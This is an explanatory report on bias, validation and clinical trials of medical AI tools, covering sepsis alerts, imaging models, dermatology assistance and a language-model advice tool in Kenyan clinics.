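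Inputs can also be less reliable for some patients than for others. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, are more likely to read too high in people with dark skin, so a model that uses the reading can get a falsely reassuring number. The checklist describes a stroke model whose predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury, which have little to do with strokes but are recorded more often for people who see doctors often. Someone who can't afford to see a doctor has fewer such entries, whatever their risk of stroke. Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, warn more generally that the absence of a measurement can itself be related to the outcome.

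Nobody can audit a model's performance for a group that the data don't identify. In MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, race and type of insurance are missing for about 100,000 images because the hospital collected them only for patients admitted to intensive care. Evaluations can also leave out whole countries. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI evaluations in clinical settings in which every study came from a high-income country.

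### What 20 patients can show

Suppose a hospital tests a cancer model on its own patients. The model detects 400 of 500 cancers in the largest group and 16 of 20 in a smaller one. Both rates are 80%, but the second is much less certain. A common formula for the 95% interval is

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of cancers detected, n is the number of patients with cancer, and z is 1.96.

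| Group | Detected | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 400 of 500 | 80% | 76–83% |
| Small | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |

The model might work better in the small group than in the large one, or it might miss four cancers in ten there. A doctor who read "80% in both groups" would conclude that the model is equally good for both, but the data don't support that conclusion.

A model can have a high overall detection rate and still miss many cancers in a small group of patients. If it detects 90% of cancers in a group of 950 cancer patients and half in a group of 50, its overall rate is 88%. That rate would still be 85.5% if the model missed every cancer in the smaller group.

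Narrowing the interval takes many patients. To estimate a detection rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 250 patients from the group who have the disease. If 5% of patients have it and the group makes up 3% of all patients, the hospital would have to test the model on about 164,000 people. Checking whether a model's predicted percentages are accurate takes a similarly large sample. Alkan and colleagues recommend at least 200 patients who had the outcome and 200 who did not.

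The problem gets worse when auditors combine traits. Two sexes, five age bands, six categories of race and three kinds of insurance make 180 groups, many of which will contain very few patients. If an auditor tests all 180 at the usual 5% threshold, about nine will show a statistically significant difference by chance.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Label bias can affect a large group with plenty of data. US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but this team had data on its inputs, its outputs and what later happened to the patients.

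The audit covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all in primary care at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

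To measure the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the Black and White patients near the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the algorithm's label, which was how much a patient would cost. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because Black patients have less access to care. The average Black patient in the sample cost more than the average White patient ($8,442 compared with $7,540) but also had more active chronic illnesses (1.90 compared with 1.20), so the bias checklist's explanation that Black patients typically have lower costs is not quite right here. Black patients cost less per illness, at about $4,400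 compared with $6,300 for White patients. This comparison is crude, since some illnesses cost more to treat than others, but it shows how a model can predict costs well and still rank patients badly by need.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect too little treatment rather than good health. This claim is plausible, though it does not come from a survey. A feature attribution would not have helped the clinicians. It would have correctly listed the inputs that led to a low predicted cost, and "few hospital visits last year" looks like a good reason for a low risk score. To find the fault, a doctor would have needed to know that the score predicted cost. Obermeyer's team later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate.

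### Missed disease on chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for a more direct harm, in which a model calls an ill patient healthy. They trained networks on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined, totalling 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is the share of patients with a disease label for whom the model reported "no finding". If a hospital used such a model to decide whose scan to read first, these patients would wait longest.

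In the Boston data, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, it was higher for Hispanic women than for white women. In the collection from the US National Institutes of Health, by contrast, the rates were highest for men and for patients over 80. But its test set had only 37 images labeled "no finding" from patients over 80, so the result for that age group may be due to chance.

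The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that this pattern fits only selective underdiagnosis, because a model that was simply worse for these groups would have made more errors of both kinds. But training can also bias a model towards predicting "healthy" for a group in which most people are healthy, which would produce the same pattern without any unfairness in earlier care. This explanation would fit the result for patients under 20 better than the result for patients on Medicaid.

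Whether the leaning is a fault depends partly on who is asking. Take two invented groups of 1,000 patients.

| | Group with much disease | Group with little disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 500 | 100 |
| Ill patients the model calls healthy | 100 (20%) | 30 (30%) |
| Healthy patients the model calls healthy | 400 | 810 |
| Chance that "healthy" is wrong | 20% | 3.6% |

The model is more likely to miss an ill patient in the second group, but its "healthy" results are also more reliable there. The X-ray audit found the same kind of reversal, with reports of no finding tending to be right more often for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones. When one group has more disease than another, no model that makes errors can have the same rate of missed disease, the same rate of false alarms and equally reliable "healthy" results in both groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and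 colleagues give priority to missed disease because a patient wrongly called healthy may get no care.

The labels are also uncertain, because software extracted them from radiologists' written reports and nobody had checked whether it was equally accurate for every group. The radiologists may also have missed some findings, which would then be missing from the labels.

These gaps persist in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) also used the Boston X-rays to audit a model trained on images paired with text. The rate of false "no finding" results differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group had more than 25,000 images, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

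### Race in the image

Neural networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, although the image doesn't record race and radiologists generally believe that they can't tell it from one. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks that did this with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

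The team then tested whether other patient characteristics could explain the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and build raised it to about 0.65. The information was also not confined to one part of the image. When the team covered the regions marked by saliency maps, the AUC stayed at 0.67 or above, and in most cases one ninth of the image was almost as good as the whole. A heatmap over the lungs would therefore not rule out that a model was using race, just as it would not rule out the use of traces of the hospital. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* (2022) similarly concludes that people can't tell by looking at the images whether a system discriminates.

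Other teams have had mixed results. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but they were much less accurate on race and did worse at other hospitals. The paper attributes their limited success on race to other traits that differ between racial groups in large populations. An earlier study by Jabbour's team, which later ran the JAMA experiment, got an AUC of 0.66 on chest X-rays, with a wide interval (0.54 to 0.79) because it had only 1,296 patients. By contrast, *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so leaving race out of a patient's record may not keep it out of the prediction.

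Gichoya's networks could recognise race, but they were trained to do so, and a network trained to detect pneumonia might not use the same information.

### A fair model in a new hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this next step in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, varying the disease, the patient trait and the training method. To measure how much information about a trait such as age a disease model had encoded, they froze its internal features and tried to predict the trait from them. Models whose features predicted the trait better also tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the combinations they report. The largest gaps, between age groups, reached 30 percentage points. The correlations suggest that models use such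 traits as shortcuts but can't prove it, because something else about the training could both strengthen the encoding of the trait and widen the gaps.

Some methods for reducing these gaps give more weight to patients from small groups, and others penalise a network if its features reveal the trait. At the hospital where the models were trained, several of these methods closed the gaps with little loss of overall accuracy. But among models that detected "no finding", those with smaller gaps in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration, so a score of 34% would mean something different for different groups.

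The improvement in fairness often did not carry over to other X-ray collections. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five, including ones from Spain and Vietnam, across 16 combinations of disease and trait. In five combinations, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. Overall accuracy carried over much better, so a hospital could confirm that a model still worked well on average and wrongly assume that it was still fair.

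One model trained on X-rays from Stanford missed disease about equally often in women and men there. On the Boston images, the unchanged model's miss rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, which left it 3.2 points higher for women.

Yang and colleagues found that performance gaps between patient groups at new hospitals were smaller on average when they chose the models whose features revealed the least about patients' traits than when they chose the models with the smallest gaps in Boston. Choosing models by the first method can help developers, but it doesn't guarantee a fair result at any particular hospital. The researchers want hospitals to keep monitoring results for each group after they start using a model. They also note that removing a trait such as sex would make a model worse when the trait is medically relevant, as in breast cancer.

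### A fair model with unequal help

All these audits tested models alone, whereas Groh and colleagues tested how a gap between patient groups changes when doctors use a model's advice. Earlier audits of dermatology models had often found systematic errors, especially on dark skin. In one published in 2022, Daneshjou and colleagues assembled a more diverse set of images and found that existing models did worse on dark skin, but that further training on those images closed the gap. Groh's team avoided this problem by using a model that was about equally accurate on all skin tones.

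For the experiment, researchers recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors, along with trainees and other physicians, from 39 countries. Participants saw photographs without patient histories, drawn from a set of 364 that covered 46 skin diseases, and typed up to three diagnoses for each. If none of their diagnoses matched the model's suggestion, they could ignore the suggestion, add it to their list or put it first. The researchers classed skin tone on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale and counted the two darkest types as dark.

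Without help, dermatologists included the right diagnosis in their list for 38% of images and primary care doctors for 19%. Across all participants, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin than on light skin. Among primary care doctors who said they saw mostly or only white patients, the gap was seven points.

The model's first choice was right in only 47% of cases, but it helped both dermatologists and primary care doctors. On the eight main diseases, the share of correct first diagnoses rose from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary care doctors. But the primary care doctors' accuracy gap between light and dark skin widened by about five points. About a third of the images showed dark skin, so their overall gain of nine points would mean a gain of about 11 points on light skin and six on dark.

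An audit of the model would have missed the widening gap, since the model was fair. Groh and colleagues propose that the model's suggestions made doctors consider diseases they could not rule out, and that generalists know less about what can be ruled out on dark skin, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. The gap did not widen significantly for dermatologists, but a direct comparison with generalists was significant only when any diagnosis on the list counted, not just the first.

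Wrong suggestions did little damage. They lowered the accuracy of first diagnoses by 1.2 points in both groups, which could be due to chance, and doctors replaced a correct first diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. This looks far better than the mammography results, but these doctors had far fewer correct diagnoses to abandon. A primary care doctor whose first diagnosis is right 13% of the time can abandon a correct one in at most 13 cases out of 100. When all three of their own diagnoses were wrong, primary care doctors put a wrong suggestion first in 14% of cases.

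The layout of the screen affected accuracy more than the wrong suggestions did. Participants chose from three buttons, and the one for making the model's suggestion their first diagnosis was at the top for half of them and at the bottom for the other half. When it was at the bottom, first diagnoses made with the model's help were 12 points less accurate for dermatologists and seven points less accurate for primary care doctors.

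A single photograph is a poor substitute for an examination. The primary care doctors were 4.4 percentage points more likely to refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist, which might protect some of the patients they misdiagnosed.

The evidence that AI help widens the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin still comes from one experiment. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, searched the literature in June 2026 and found 16 studies that compared doctors' or students' accuracy on light and dark skin. Accuracy was lower on dark skin in 11, higher in three and about the same in two. Only Groh's study measured how AI help affects the gap. The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. All the studies came from North America or Europe, and none from a place where most patients have dark skin, so it is unclear whether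 these diagnoses are inherently harder or doctors have had too little practice with them.

### What one explanation leaves out

In the experiment with the model biased by patient age, clinicians saw a heatmap that pointed to the wrong feature. When a model has little training data on patients of a certain kind, its explanations may show no such sign. Suppose the kidney model gives two patients a score of 34% and lists the same inputs in the same order, but its training data contained 40,000 patients like the first and 40 like the second. The SHAP formula does not include the number of similar patients in training, so the attributions can be identical. The second score deserves less confidence, but the doctor cannot see this on the screen.

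Similar past cases are a partial exception. If a doctor's patient has dark skin and every "similar" image on the screen shows light skin, she has a clue that the model was trained on few patients like hers. But she could also conclude that skin tone doesn't affect the model's predictions.

She would learn more from results for each group, provided that they come with intervals. A detection rate of 80% would reassure her if she saw it alone. If she also saw that it meant 16 of 20 cases, and that the true rate is probably between 58% and 92%, she would realize that nobody knows how well the model works for this patient. She still couldn't tell whether today's prediction is wrong or, with an interval that wide, how far to discount it, but she would have a reason to repeat a test or examine the patient again before relying on the score.

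Software can also warn that a patient differs from those in the training data. The simplest version checks each input against that data, and would flag a 15-year-old if the model had learned only from adults. For images, it can measure how far a scan's internal features lie from those of the training scans. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (2026) gives the example of a model trained only on scans from one large cancer centre, which may fail in a community hospital with other scanners, contrast agents and patients. If the program has to give a result for every scan, it may give a wrong one for a scan unlike any in its training data. Such a warning would not have caught the error that Obermeyer's audit found, because the Black patients there were not unusual and the label was biased for all of them.

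A system can also abstain, giving no answer when its uncertainty is too high. This prevents some bad advice, but it can replace a gap in accuracy with a gap in who gets an answer. Suppose a model is right in 90% of the cases it answers, for both light and dark skin, but abstains for five of every 100 patients with light skin and 40 of every 100 with dark skin. An audit of its answers alone would show no gap between the groups. Auditors therefore need to count abstentions as well as errors in each group.

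### Who has to disclose results, and who reads them

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues want regulators to check for unequal underdiagnosis before approving a model. In 2024, Yang and colleagues noted that the FDA did not require external validation of clinical AI and relied on makers' own assessments. In its 2026 guidance on decision-support software, the FDA only recommends that makers describe their validation.

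Two US rules from 2024 went further. The first, which covers the certification of electronic record software, required developers to give users access to a list of "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply, including who was in the training data and how the developers had tested the tool for validity and fairness. In December 2025, the US health department proposed to remove this requirement. The second rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. It required hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A hospital could comply without publishing results for any group.

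Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to state, where appropriate, how well a system performs for the specific groups it is meant for.

Even a complete disclosure may be hard to use. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether a model in use is biased. One maker could report how often its model misses disease in each group, and another how often a "healthy" result is correct in each group. As the invented example of two groups showed, the group that does better on one of these measures can do worse on the other.

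Doctors in the sepsis experiments spent little time on explanations that were already on the screen, so it also seems unlikely that a busy doctor would stop between patients to open a document about training data. Groh's participants could not have used accuracy figures for patient groups, because the researchers told them only that the model was "not perfectly accurate". The researchers withheld its accuracy partly because they thought this matched practice, where a doctor may know that a tool is approved but not how well it works for her own patients. A similar experiment could show some doctors the model's results for the patient's group and test whether they rely on it less where it is weak.

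The people who buy software for a hospital are more likely to have time to read the figures. They can also ask for a test on local patients, but few hospitals could test 164,000 people to get a precise result for a small group. Hospitals could pool their data, though a model that is fair on average across ten hospitals can still be unfair in one of them.

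## Trials and evaluations in live care

An audit of past records can show which patients a model gets wrong, but not whether using the model improves patients' outcomes. Any improvement depends on whether the score arrives before the doctor has acted, whether she reads it, and whether it changes what she does. Sepsis alerts are the best case for studying these steps because hundreds of US hospitals use them and several teams have studied the same few systems.

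### Four designs and what each leaves open

| Design | What researchers compare | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Scores and outcomes of patients from another place or period | The score may depend on what doctors there had already done |
| Silent running | Live scores, hidden from staff, and later outcomes | Nobody responds to the scores, so benefits and harms stay unknown |
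| Before-and-after comparison | Patients treated before and after the launch | Anything else that changed in the meantime |
| Randomised trial | Patients, clinicians or wards that chance assigned to the system or to usual care | Colleagues share what they learn, and rare harms may not appear |

Before-and-after comparisons can mislead even when nothing else in the hospital changes. Suppose 40 of 200 patients with sepsis died in the year before a hospital introduced an alert, a mortality of 20%. The next year, 40 of 200 similar patients die, but the alert also prompts doctors to diagnose 50 milder cases they would previously have treated as simple infections, and one of these patients dies. Mortality falls to 41 in 250, or about 16%, although the alert saved nobody. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, recommends checking such studies for changes in the mix of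 patients, earlier trends, and concurrent improvement projects.

### The Epic model outside its maker's tests

Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software, released a sepsis model in 2018. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

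Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, so it flagged about 840 of these stays and missed about 1,710. Its specificity was 83%, so it also flagged about 6,100 stays without sepsis, and 88% of its alerts were false. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, but that misreads the AUC. The model classified about 80% of stays correctly, while a model that never issued an alert would have classified 93% correctly.

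Many of the true alerts also concerned patients whom doctors were already treating. Only about 7% of the patients with sepsis had an alert and had not received antibiotics in time. They numbered roughly 180, or one in 39 of the almost 7,000 patients with an alert.

Part of the gap between the two AUC ranges comes from the definition of sepsis, which Epic based on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone are too imprecise to show when sepsis began.

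### Alerts that come after the doctor has noticed

The time recorded as the start of sepsis matters because an ordinary validation can count an alert as early even when the doctor acted first. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m., orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. The model's score rises at 3 p.m., partly because of those orders, and triggers an alert. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 6 p.m. The validation would count this as three hours' warning, although the doctor had acted an hour before the alert.

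*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the Epic sepsis model's performance using only predictions made before successively earlier points in each patient's stay. 2 Minute Medicine and the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) report the results.

| Predictions that count | AUC |
|---|---|
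| All, including those after sepsis began | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 |

In about 85% of sepsis cases, signs of treatment appeared before the patient met the criteria. For most patients, then, a warning could have given the doctor new information only during the period covered by the last row, when the model did no better than guessing.

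*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 commentary, concludes that the model had learned "clinician suspicion, not physiology." This is probably part of the explanation, since the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. The invented model whose score rose when a doctor ordered a lactate test had the same fault. But a patient whom nobody suspects of sepsis has also had few tests, so the model had less data early on, whatever it had learned. The commentary also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

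The formal criteria for sepsis may be met too late to serve as a prediction target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the criteria on which many sepsis models are trained. A model that predicted those criteria perfectly four hours ahead would still have been three hours later than these clinicians. However, reading cases about sepsis probably made them quicker to suspect it than they would be on a ward.

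### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can train further on its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still ran the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four US health systems. The researchers set the threshold in each health system so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

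| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at the threshold (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted | 7.1 h | 3.4 h | 1.4 h | 3.2 h |

The AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only predictions made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The new version therefore seems to have largely corrected the fault that Kamran's team found. But the hospitals differ a great deal. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, its alerts would miss far more than 40% of cases. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but four out of five of its flagged patients don't have sepsis, because sepsis is rare there.

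In the first hour, the model's scores are reliable only with a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. The 60% sensitivity applies to the other 70%, so the model could have warned of about 42% of all cases there.

Staff would also see many more alerts than the table suggests. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but the table counts each patient only once, however often their score crosses the threshold. Wong and colleagues also counted every score above the threshold, and found 21 to 35 for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. Sivaraman and colleagues note that clinicians often complain that prediction tools flag irrelevant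 patients or ones they already know about.

The hospitals kept the old version running silently on the same patients, where its AUC was 0.65 to 0.84. This comparison is fairer than one between two periods, but it may slightly favour the new version. Patients counted as having sepsis only if they had a culture and antibiotics, and the new version's alerts may have led staff to order both for patients who would otherwise have had neither. Those alerts would then have counted as correct. The rate of sepsis did not change after the launch, which is reassuring, although the same number of diagnoses could have gone to somewhat different patients. The study did not measure whether the alerts helped patients live longer.

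### Promptly confirmed alerts in the TREWS study

In 2022, Adams and colleagues examined mortality in a study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University that asks a clinician to confirm or dismiss the suspicion. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.1 points for the absolute difference.

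No one assigned patients to a prompt or a late response, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* suggests that patients whose alerts waited may have had an overstretched team. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive on quiet shifts, where staff confirm 800 alerts promptly and 12% of patients die. Another 1,000 arrive on busy shifts, where staff confirm only 200 promptly and 20% die. Even if confirming an alert had no effect, mortality would be 13.6% among patients with prompt confirmation and 18.4% among the others.

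Roy Adams told Freethink that a broad team of experts had tried to control for as many such factors as possible. But adjustment can only use what the record contains, and records seldom show how stretched the nurses were. When a patient has unusual symptoms, the case may also be hard to recognise, which can both delay confirmation and make treatment harder.

Even with better adjustment, the study could not show how patients would have fared without TREWS, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. Even if prompt confirmation saves lives, a doctor who had already recognised sepsis would confirm the alert at once, and might have treated the patient just as quickly without it. The design therefore does not support the October 2026 commentary's description of the study as a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality".

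TREWS users came to rely on the system. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 of them and found that they saw themselves as working with it rather than handing their judgement over. They did not need a deep understanding of machine learning to work this way. Their trust came from experience with the system, validation, expert endorsement, and a design that left the decision to them.

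The Toronto clinicians had expected to build trust in much the same way, but trust based on incomplete experience can be misplaced. TREWS users learn what happened to the patients it flagged but seldom hear about those it missed. Some of the interviewers were affiliated with Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS.

### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts and mammography

Randomisation removes the problem of busy and quiet shifts, because chance spreads them over both groups. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts measured what happened to patients, rather than accuracy alone. One of the three was a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, which randomly assigned groups rather than individual patients. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics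 within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care. After three hours, the difference was 5.5 percentage points.

An alert can therefore make treatment faster. But the figures cover only patients who had sepsis, so they don't count antibiotics that doctors may have given other patients because of false alerts. It would take a much larger trial to find out whether treating eight more patients per 100 promptly saved any lives.

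In the breast screening trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers in Sweden randomised more than 100,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. For the others, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's marks on suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the number of readings by 44%.

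Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed clear. The results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Screening with the software met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading, but the result doesn't establish that it was better.

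The software's benefit in MASAI is compatible with Dratsch's experiment, in which wrong suggestions misled most of the radiologists. Dratsch's team made errors common and measured how readers responded to them. MASAI measured the combined effect of all the software's advice, at its real error rate, and a new division of labour between readers. MASAI's radiologists may have followed wrong advice just as readily but still done better overall because wrong advice was rare. MASAI tested one program in one country's screening programme, so a hospital with different software or less experienced readers can't assume the same result.

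A sepsis alert is harder to check than a mark on a mammogram, and experts may disagree even afterwards about whether the patient had sepsis.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to a language model during the visit and automatically returns advice. A red alert marks anything that looks wrong or harmful. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment with a nearly identical version of the tool.

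*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial in 16 of the clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which used GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the group without it. Yet the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the AI. The direction changed because the adjusted analysis compared officers within the same clinic, and the two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. In Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and 24 saw one without. In Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often in clinics like Kawangware,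 that would raise the AI group's raw failure rate regardless of the AI's effect.

Adjusting for the clinic is reasonable, and the estimates favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. But the result changed direction after adjustment, which makes it less secure, and it wasn't statistically significant before or after. Agweyu and colleagues put the effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Hospital admissions and deaths were too rare to compare, and the team estimates that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in them.

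Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. The officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. Since officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, they must have followed it partly or not at all in at least 521 of those 716. In these clinics, ignoring good advice was evidently a much bigger problem than accepting bad advice. The experts saw only the notes, so officers may sometimes have had good reasons they didn't record.

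Officers with the tool wrote better notes, which more often included an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The researchers take this as strong evidence of better care, but the tool works by commenting on notes, so the notes could improve more than the care they describe. Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever, for instance, did not change measurably. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, while the language model cost $0.04.

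The abstract describes the assistance as safe, but according to the paper's discussion, a trial of this size could have missed rare, severe harms. A newer model than GPT-4o would presumably give better advice, but this would do little for patients whose clinical officers didn't follow the advice.

### A tool that doctors stopped opening

AI Consult appears automatically, but clinicians may stop using a tool they have to open themselves. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week evaluation of SHAKED, a system that combines several language models, in a busy emergency department. The evaluation, published in *Nature Medicine*, followed 1,138 patients across two parallel units, one of which could use the system.

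Expert reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with AI, but chance could explain the difference.

Doctors' use of the software fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 68% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 36% chance after four hours and a 13% chance after eight.

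The decline in use across weeks and the decline within shifts need separate explanations, though Yesil attributes both to fatigue. Every week contains early and late hours, so tiredness late in a shift can't explain why doctors used the tool less in the fourth week than in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or they may have learned where the tool didn't help. Their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Within a shift, tiredness is one possible explanation, but a doctor near the end of her shift may also have fewer new patients to work up, or may be preparing to hand over the ones she has.

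Whatever the reason for the decline in use, the tool's accuracy mattered less with each hour. If opening the tool would improve care for one patient in ten, it can help 6.8 of every 100 patients when doctors open it for 68% of them, but only three when they open it for 30%. The vignette experiments don't measure this loss because they show the advice to every participant.

### Skill after months with AI

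Doctors who use a tool all the time may get worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in Polish centres that had introduced AI software to mark possible polyps during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They counted only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

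These were experienced doctors, and a drop of that size would mean missed adenomas in about six of every 100 patients. But this is a before-and-after comparison with no group of similar centres without AI, so the drop could have other causes. The patients may have had fewer adenomas in the second period, or the doctors may have been busier and examined each bowel more quickly.

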